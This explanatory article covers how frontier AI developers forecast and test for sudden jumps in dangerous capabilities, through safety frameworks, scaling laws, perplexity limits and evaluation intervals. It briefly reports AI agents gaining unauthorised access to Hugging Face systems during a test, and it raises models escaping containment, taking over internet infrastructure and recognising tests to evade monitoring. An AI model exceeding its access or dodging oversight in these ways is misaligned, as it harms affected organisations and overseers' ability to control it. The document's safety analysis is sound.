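# How AI developers handle sudden jumps in dangerous capabilities

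## What a capability jump is and why developers plan for one

A capability jump is a gain in an AI model or system's abilities that is larger, or comes earlier, than its developer expected from the previous test. Many jumps are welcome, such as an unusually large improvement in mathematics, but some are worrying because they involve skills that could help cause severe harm, like making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Worrying jumps occur mainly in frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Their developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

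All five have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when they appear. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, defined in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards reduce the risk, for example by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering out misuse, restricting access or protecting the model from theft. To check whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it could contribute to severe harm. Some of these tests measure uplift, or how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have.

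All of this depends on the developer noticing in time that a model is close to a threshold. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, delivered to a summit of governments in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the general trend of improvement is predictable because it follows the computation available for training, which was then growing eightfold a year. But he said it is very difficult to predict when a model will pick up a specific skill, such as the ability to construct biological weapons (Amodei, 2023). He compared this to a car industry in which any new model had some chance of having a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed.

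### Three different things that people call a jump

A model's ability can rise abruptly as training computation increases. Suppose a developer trains six models, each with twice the computation of the one before, and asks each to plan a twenty-step laboratory procedure. The first five never reach the end, but the sixth reaches it half the time. The developer could not have known from five scores of zero whether success was one doubling away or ten.

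An ability can also rise smoothly and still surprise its developer if the tests are far apart. Suppose a model's score on hacking tasks goes up by ten points with every doubling of training computation, and the developer has set its threshold at 50. The model scores 30 on one test and 60 on the next, which the developer runs after the computation has grown eightfold. The score rose steadily, but it passed 50 between the two tests.

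In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) worried that a model can overshoot a threshold at which the company meant to stop. This can happen because developers train models in discrete sizes, and a serious evaluation takes time and probably some extra training. Anthropic therefore decided to test at fixed intervals and to keep a safety margin between the point where a test gives warning and the point where the danger begins. It measured both the intervals and the margin in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so that models trained by different methods could be compared on one scale.

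Capabilities can also improve without anyone retraining the model. For example, a model that gets one attempt per trial at breaking into a practice network might succeed in 1 trial out of 20. If an engineer writes a program that lets the same model run commands, keep notes and try again after an error, it might succeed in 8 out of 20. Such a program is called an agent scaffold, or harness. It lets a model plan, use tools, check its work and continue over many steps. Building one is a form of elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do. Other forms include better prompts, fine-tuning (a short round of further training) and more computation at the time of use.

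Anthropic counted this kind of gain from the start. Its 2023 definition of a model at the next danger level included any model that could do the dangerous thing immediately, or after further work (including scaffolds, tools and prompt engineering) costing less than 1% of the original training. Under this definition, a test of the bare model measures only part of the danger, because it leaves out what someone could cheaply add.

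The three cases call for different defences. More frequent tests would have caught the hacking model at a score near 50. They would have helped much less with the laboratory model, whose score looked the same just before the jump as it had long before. For that model, the developer needs a forecast or an easier test that registers partial progress. Tests scheduled around training will miss the scaffold altogether, because adding one involves no training. Real cases are harder to sort than invented ones. When a score leaps between two models, the new model may have gained an ability, or the developer may have done a poor job of eliciting the old model's abilities.

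### How developers make a frontier model, and where a jump can appear

Development begins with initial training, in which the developer trains a large neural network to predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and computer code. After each batch of predictions, a training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Abrupt rises and overshoots between tests can both happen at this stage, and test results are hard to interpret. A half-trained model has not yet gone through the later steps that make it useful, so it may score low on a capability that those steps would bring out. Anthropic also warned that performance may not rise in proportion to computation in the middle of a training run.

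Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. A new post-training technique can make a model much more capable without the large increase in computation that would prompt a test, which is why Anthropic's first policy also called for tests at set time intervals. Post-training can also hide a capability. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may fail an evaluation by declining to answer, and a careless tester would record the refusal as inability.

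Internal deployment comes next, often well before the public hears of the model. The developer's own staff and systems start to use it, typically for programming and research. They build scaffolds around it and learn what it can do in long stretches of real work, so a jump may first appear inside the company even though the model itself hasn't changed. The model also already poses risks at this stage. Anthropic distinguished deployment risks, which come from people using a model (its own employees included), from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. A thief could steal the weights, or a sufficiently capable model could escape during internal use, so a test just before release comes too late to guard against either.

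A developer releases a model by opening it to customers through an app or a programming interface, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. It usually also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders then build scaffolds that the developer never tried. Anthropic's first policy covered this case. If it became clear that a released model could pass a danger test it had earlier failed, the company would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. A developer that has published the weights cannot do this because it cannot take them back.

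### What the developers say about the danger

The heads of three leading developers, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, are among the signatories to the *Statement on AI Risk*. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released it on 30 May 2023 (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Its single sentence says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it committed them to very little. The statement gives no probability, doesn't explain how extinction would come about, and doesn't mention the speed of AI progress.

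They have since been more specific. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). In September he discussed an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, had gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports his warning that a more capable group of similarly misaligned agents could, within six to twelve months, take over large parts of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a catastrophe as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so its chief executive was warning that the kind of event the policy exists to prevent could happen within a year.

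OpenAI's current position dates from 30 November 2026, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* includes their argument that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that they favour basing those thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Amodei's 2023 point applies to that choice, because a general measure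 can improve quite steadily and provide little warning of a particular dangerous skill.

Hassabis has been more restrained recently. At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, he described incidents of AI agents exploiting security flaws as early warning shots, Rai reported. He was warning about worse security breaches rather than extinction.

All three men run companies that sell the technology they warn about, and Anthropic listed its shares two weeks before Amodei's latest essay, in which he asked Congress for new safety laws. Their statements are therefore poor evidence of how large the risk is, but they do mean that these companies cannot later claim a dangerous jump was unthinkable.

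Meta and xAI are less clear cases. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed the 2023 statement, "but notably not Meta", according to its announcement on an online forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*. Two xAI co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed it.

The two companies' frameworks also differ in what they cover and what they commit to. The research non-profit METR compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that Meta's contains every element on its list, including a promise to stop development if a model reaches Meta's critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. But Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and leaves out AI that escapes control or automates AI research. xAI's policy does cover loss of control, but METR found no conditions in it for halting development, no stated intention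 to elicit a model's full capabilities and no timetable for evaluations. Those parts of a framework would help most in catching a jump.

### From one company's policy to twelve

The idea of a safety framework came from METR, which in 2023 was a team called ARC Evals at the Alignment Research Center. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that the team wanted developers to be able to identify when further scaling becomes too dangerous, and to react appropriately. Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Amodei described the logic as if-then: if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic will not deploy it or train a stronger one until certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic conceded that the biosafety analogy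 has a weakness, because the pathogens at the highest biosafety levels already exist, while the upper AI levels describe systems that no one has built. The company likened its task to "building the airplane while flying it".

By May 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own frameworks. That month, at a summit in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea secured a common set of pledges from sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the companies agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,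 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold, which bears directly on jumps. The requirement to assess risks before and during training is softer because it applies only "as appropriate".

The pledges were voluntary, and companies kept them unevenly. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework by a summit in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later, but METR found only twelve published policies when it made its comparison in December 2025. Six of the original sixteen signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) are not on METR's list.

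METR's count also gives a rough idea of how seriously companies' written policies treat the possibility of a jump. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment, nine state when or how often the company will run evaluations, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven include full elicitation, the least common element. The count covers what companies have written, not what they do, and parts of it are out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1. California's Senate Bill 53 also now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so the document is no longer voluntary in that state.

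The fuller frameworks follow the same steps, all of which were in Anthropic's first policy. First, the developer predicts what the next model will be able to do. Anthropic promised internal forecasts before each training run, and researchers now also track trends such as the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The developer then tests the model at set points, drawing out as much capability as it can, because the results are worth little otherwise. Next, it judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or only triggered a cautious warning. Finally, it responds by switching on safeguards it has prepared or by pausing until they are ready. Anthropic also planned for the case where every earlier step had failed and a model had already passed the next danger level during training.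 The company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its chief executive and head of security would meet to decide whether to delete them.

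## Predicting jumps before a model is trained

A developer can forecast one thing about an untrained model quite well, which is how accurately it will predict text on average. It trains a series of small models, plots each one's average prediction error (the loss) against its training computation, and extends the curve to the size it plans to build. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. A common form is

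L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

where L is the loss, C is the training computation, and the developer fits the constants a, b and c to the small models. The first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant c stays, because no model can predict text perfectly. A sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" has several reasonable endings.

Particular abilities are much harder to forecast because each one contributes so little to a model's overall accuracy. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on Language Models*, expressed overall accuracy as a weighted sum of accuracy at grammar, factual knowledge, mathematics and so on. In his example mathematics has a weight of one in ten thousand, so if a model went from getting every mathematics problem wrong to getting every one right, its overall accuracy would rise by a hundredth of a percentage point. Wei also sorted the 202 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection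 of language-model tests, and found that performance rose smoothly with scale on only 29% of them.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

Much of the argument about sudden jumps goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they argued that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of their examples, arithmetic, the smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, got almost no three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) notes that no one knows how to predict the scale at which such an improvement will begin.

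Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer consists of 30 tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^30.

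| Chance that each token is right | Right tokens out of 30, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 27.0 | 4% |
| 0.97 | 29.1 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a good model can appear to go from nearly useless to fairly reliable when its accuracy on each token has improved only slightly.

To test this, Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how far each one was from the correct answer, and the jump became a steady improvement. With larger test sets, they found that some smaller models got a few answers right where earlier tests had recorded none. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks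 the right option first. The researchers also produced sudden jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

In 2022, Wei and his co-authors accepted that exact matching could disguise gradual progress, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice questions, where the model does not have to produce a long answer. The later finding about multiple-choice scoring weakens their argument, since ranking one option above another is also all-or-nothing. The finding removes most of the evidence that jumps are common in the underlying skill, but it doesn't prove that every ability grows smoothly.

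### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

If the underlying skill does grow smoothly, a developer should be able to forecast it by choosing a score that reflects gradual improvement. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4, as described in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code, using small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would solve short programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation.

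For the programming forecast, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate across problems, rather than the raw success rate. In the 30-token example, that logarithm is 30 × log p, which changes gradually even while p^30 rises sharply. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Its forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

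Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, OpenAI could only use this method on problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This restriction matters a great deal for safety. A developer can forecast an ability that its small models already show very faintly, but if they never succeed, like the first five models in the laboratory example, it has nothing to extrapolate.

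OpenAI also reported that the trend among earlier models would have wrongly predicted GPT-4's performance on a task called Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model must judge whether someone made a good bet given what they knew at the time. Among several earlier models, the larger ones did worse because they judged the bet by how it turned out, but GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. The report's published forecasts did not cover hacking, biological weapons or any other dangerous capability.

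Later work suggests that HumanEval was a favourable case. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found that performance on specific tasks followed a simple, predictable trend only 39% of the time. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

### Why a smooth score does not remove the danger

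The scoring-rule argument is a good one about measurement, but many kinds of harm are themselves all-or-nothing. If a laboratory procedure has thirty steps and any mistake ruins the product, the harsh scoring rule describes the real outcome. Raising the chance of success at each step from 0.90 to 0.99 changes the overall result from almost certain failure to probable success. A developer may therefore measure smooth improvement in a model while the risk of harm jumps.

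The same arithmetic means that a small error in predicting the per-step success rate can cause a large error in the forecast. Suppose the developer predicts that its next model will get each step right 95% of the time, and the true figure is 97%. The chance of completing all thirty steps is then 40% instead of the 21% it expected. A developer that wants to forecast the harm needs to know the precise per-step rate and the number of steps.

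Real tasks differ from this mathematical model in ways that mostly increase the danger. A person can do the steps that the AI can't do reliably, so an AI that would fail alone may still provide a lot of uplift. Some systems may also detect their own mistakes. If a system retries each failed step once, with the same chance of success, an AI that gets 90% of steps right completes 99% of them. Its chance of finishing the whole task rises from 4% to 74% without any retraining. The real gain would be smaller, because mistakes usually aren't independent and systems often miss them, but a forecast based on training computation leaves it out.

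Some jumps might also reflect a change in how a model solves a task. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reserves the word "emergence" for cases where a model succeeds at a task because it has formed new, simpler internal representations. An example would be a model that had memorised thousands of sums and then learned to carry digits. Trends from smaller models could then stop predicting the larger model's performance, because the larger model would be using a different method. Forecasters would need evidence from inside the model, not just a better scoring rule.

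### Forecasting from other models' results

Developers can also base forecasts on public models instead of their own small ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the results of about a hundred public models. Models that do well on one standard benchmark tend to do well on others, so the paper compresses each model's scores into a few numbers for general ability. It then fits an S-shaped curve between those numbers and performance on a harder task. To forecast how a stronger model will do on that task, developers estimate its general ability and read the expected performance off the curve. The paper reports that this worked for several supposedly emergent abilities, and that simple benchmarks could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent.

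An S-shaped curve is flat at the bottom, so this method also needs some models that have begun to succeed. Snell and colleagues partly solved this problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on the task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would have. From the results, they could sometimes predict its appearance in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That warning is useful if the developer knows which ability to look for, but a new model may use far more than four times the computation of earlier ones.

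In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models. For their forecasts, they chose a method that uses a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons judged by people, then uses that rating to predict its score as an agent. They predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, and that agents with little elicitation would solve 54%.

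Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. With mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, the same model solved about 74%, twenty points above the forecast for weakly elicited agents. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored recent gains from letting models compute for longer when answering. The underestimate is the more serious error for safety because it concerns what an unskilled user could get from a model with very little work.

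### How well trends have predicted recent agents

METR's time horizon is a more direct way to forecast agents' abilities, because it measures the length of the tasks they can complete. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by other groups were about four months.

Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time is used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about 60 minutes. From the long-run trend of doubling every seven months, a developer would have expected the best model of February 2026 to reach a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, nearly four times as long. A four-month doubling time would have given eight hours, and an 89-day one about seventeen.

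METR's current tasks also can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, had a horizon of at least that length. Forecasters can't tell from this lower bound whether the model was a jump or on trend.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks progress on cyber tasks, which are much closer to a capability threshold than general software work. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded AISI's trend. This miss is worse than an error about a general benchmark because AISI was tracking a dangerous skill with tests built for the purpose. The two results may mark the start of a steeper trend rather than isolated jumps, but a developer that had scheduled its safeguards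 by the old trend would have been late in either case.

### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the industry base shared safety limits on how well a model predicts text after initial training, the quantity that developers can forecast best. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that initial training creates most of what is surprising in a model, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw it out. He therefore wants developers to track this measure and publish it.

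His measure is log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss in a scaling law. For a text of N tokens it is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

To calculate log-perplexity, a tester runs the model on text it did not see in training. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the tester records the probability it gave to the token that actually does. The tester then averages the logarithms of those probabilities and reverses the sign. Lower values are better, and perfect prediction would give zero. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to this value. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as in predicting a coin toss.

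OpenAI takes its test text from its own internal code, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki linked several values to abilities that appeared in OpenAI's models. The middle column below shows each value as an average probability (geometric mean) for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
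|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning, which led to today's reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | "Transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot yet name |

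The entry at 0.76 is the most vivid example of a jump. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year. After the company upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to old questions began appearing one after another in a single thread on its internal chat. Pachocki expects something similar between 0.68 and 0.70, but he said that OpenAI does not know what the new abilities will be and may not be testing for them. OpenAI's safety framework, however, depends on testing for capabilities the company has named in advance.

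He also acknowledged that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, replied more bluntly that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on the graph (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a post on the forum LessWrong that predates the essay, makes the same complaint in an imagined dialogue, where a forecaster can extend the perplexity line as far as anyone likes but has no idea which ability comes next.

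Pachocki's list describes what has already happened, and it is weak evidence that perplexity has any special connection with the abilities, because anything that changed steadily over those years, even the calendar date, would correlate with them about as well. The case for perplexity therefore depends on his broader claim that better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities. If he is right, a large fall in perplexity is a reason to expect surprises and test widely, even though it doesn't show which abilities to test for.

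Pachocki also proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Developers would commit not to cross these limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He expects existing methods for checking a model's intentions to get worse, partly because models will become better at recognising tests. He also fears that AI-driven research could speed up initial training before monitoring catches up.

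The plan would begin with one limit and the conditions developers must meet before passing it, followed by a framework for later limits. OpenAI added in its statement of 30 November that the conditions for the first limit should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he has not proposed that range as the limit.

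### Objections to a perplexity limit

Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Laboratories use different test sets and training data, perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, it misses advances made after initial training, and no one knows the lowest value a model could reach.

The last of these, the unknown floor, makes it difficult to choose a limit. The floor is the constant c in the scaling law, the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. A model that goes from 0.76 to 0.68 has eliminated half of its avoidable error if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, but only about a sixth if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects that, close to the floor, smaller falls in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Equal steps on the scale could then allow increasingly large jumps in ability, which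 a safety limit should prevent.

A lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 40% and the most likely wrong token 35%, while another gives the right token 45% and a wrong one 50%. The second has the lower perplexity but would choose the wrong token. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this mathematically and finds that perplexity will not always favour the more accurate of two models. This is a fairly minor problem for a safety limit, since no one is proposing to use perplexity to decide whether a particular answer is right. But it is a reason to keep "other measurements" in the agreement.

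Comparing models from different companies is harder. If one model splits a line of code into ten tokens and another splits it into five, and both give the whole line the same probability, they predict it equally well, but the second has twice the loss per token. Researchers can correct for this by measuring loss per character. They have more trouble correcting for training data, because a company's models may be unusually familiar with that company's style of code. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for differences in how GPT-4 and GPT-4o divide text into tokens.

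Microsoft soon showed that some comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, also promised to share progress on a test set that the two companies would keep out of training. This voluntary comparison is promising, but enforcing a limit would be harder, because a company near the limit would have an incentive to make its model look worse than it is.

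Mowshowitz reported that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. One form of this criticism is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general progress. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, rank in much the same order whether the test text is code, web pages or a mixture of other material. This makes the objection about code less likely to be right in general but does not settle it for OpenAI's own models.

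The most damaging objection is that a perplexity limit would do little to restrict improvements made after initial training. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph although almost three years separate them. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. In roughly the same period, METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's level would have permitted most of that increase. Perplexity has fallen quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, but a company that reached a limit would have a strong reason to put its effort back into post-training.

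Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He fitted a linear equation that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, from its release date and the perplexity of its base model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in perplexity.

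If the same holds for the leading closed models, a strict limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers that assumption far from certain, especially once a limit had left post-training and extra computation at the time of use as the only ways to improve. He also points out that a company might make its model's perplexity artificially high. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Halving the pace might still be worthwhile, but the remaining progress would include jumps that happen after initial training, when perplexity no longer changes and only new tests of the finished system could reveal them.

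## When tests are run and how much safety margin they leave

Forecasts miss some jumps, so developers also test their models repeatedly as the models improve. They can't test continuously, because a thorough round of dangerous-capability evaluations takes weeks, and a model may keep improving in the meantime. Developers therefore need tests that give a warning well before a model reaches a dangerous threshold, and they need to run them often enough that the warning comes in time.

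### The margin and the interval

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at some level of effective compute, D. The developer designs a test that gives a warning at any level from D/m upwards, so m is the safety margin. It runs the test each time effective compute has grown by a factor of k. In the worst case, the model is just short of D/m at one test, so no warning comes, and it has grown to almost k × D/m by the next. The developer is sure to test it before it reaches D only if

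k ≤ m

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set a fourfold interval between tests and a sixfold safety margin. A model that narrowly avoids a warning will therefore be at no more than two-thirds of the dangerous level when the next test begins. With an eightfold interval and the same margin, it could already be a third beyond that level.

The inequality assumes that results arrive at once. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and a round of testing takes t years, the condition becomes

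k × g^t ≤ m

If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it rises by about 25% in a month. That increase turns the fourfold interval into a fivefold one, which still fits within a sixfold margin but leaves room for an error of only about 20%.

Weak elicitation could easily cause a larger error than that. If poor prompting makes a model look like one with half its effective compute, the developer gets the warning at twice the intended level, and the sixfold margin shrinks to threefold. A better agent scaffold built after the test can reduce the margin in the same way.

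The calculation also depends on capability rising steadily with effective compute. A developer can't measure m without a model that has already reached the danger level, so it has to estimate m from how weaker abilities grew. For an ability that appears abruptly, the estimate may be badly wrong. In the earlier laboratory example, a test that counts only complete success gives no warning until the danger begins, so the margin is 1 and no interval between tests is short enough.

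### How long an interval lasts

Effective compute is a measure of performance, despite its name. In Anthropic's definition, effective compute has grown by a factor of K if a pretrained model does as well on relevant tasks as the baseline model would have done with K times its training computation. For a model that follows the scaling law L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c, this gives

K = ((L₀ − c) / (L₁ − c))^(1/b)

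where L₀ is the baseline model's loss and L₁ is the new model's. If b is 0.1, effective compute has grown fourfold when the avoidable part of the loss has fallen by about 13%. Anthropic planned to track it on a weighted mix of datasets from areas such as coding and science. But it called the method an open research question and said that it might replace the measure.

To turn an interval into months, a developer needs to know how fast effective compute is growing. The formula is

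months = 12 × log k / log g

The yearly growth in effective compute, g, is the growth in training computation multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models was growing four- or fivefold a year. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency a year. Fivefold growth in computation and threefold growth in efficiency give fifteenfold growth in effective compute.

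These estimates are quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues' confidence interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, so with fivefold growth in computation, effective compute could be growing 9-fold to 26-fold a year. Amodei's 2023 figure of eightfold growth in computation would give about thirtyfold growth if efficiency improved nearly fourfold a year. Anthropic used threefold growth in both computation and efficiency, or ninefold overall, in a footnote to version 3.4 of its policy, dated 8 July 2026, but only to illustrate a definition. It added that doubling the rate of progress would mean something like 81-fold growth.

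| Yearly growth in effective compute | Twofold interval | Fourfold interval | Sixfold interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 15-fold | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 30-fold | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 81-fold | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

If progress speeds up, a compute interval brings the next test forward, but a calendar interval doesn't. A developer that tests every six months would see effective compute grow about fourfold between tests at the 15-fold annual rate and ninefold at the 81-fold rate. A calendar interval is still useful for catching improvements made after pretraining, which a compute interval misses.

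Yearly averages can also make the schedule look safer than it is, because a developer's compute is used in large training runs rather than evenly over the year. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a constant speed and ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested. It reaches four times that model's compute on day 25, and testing begins. If the last model was just below the warning level and the safety margin is sixfold, the new model becomes dangerous on day 38. A month of testing would end on day 55, more than two weeks too late. To stay within its margin, the developer would have to pause the run during testing, test much faster or choose a shorter interval between tests.

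### The rules that developers adopted

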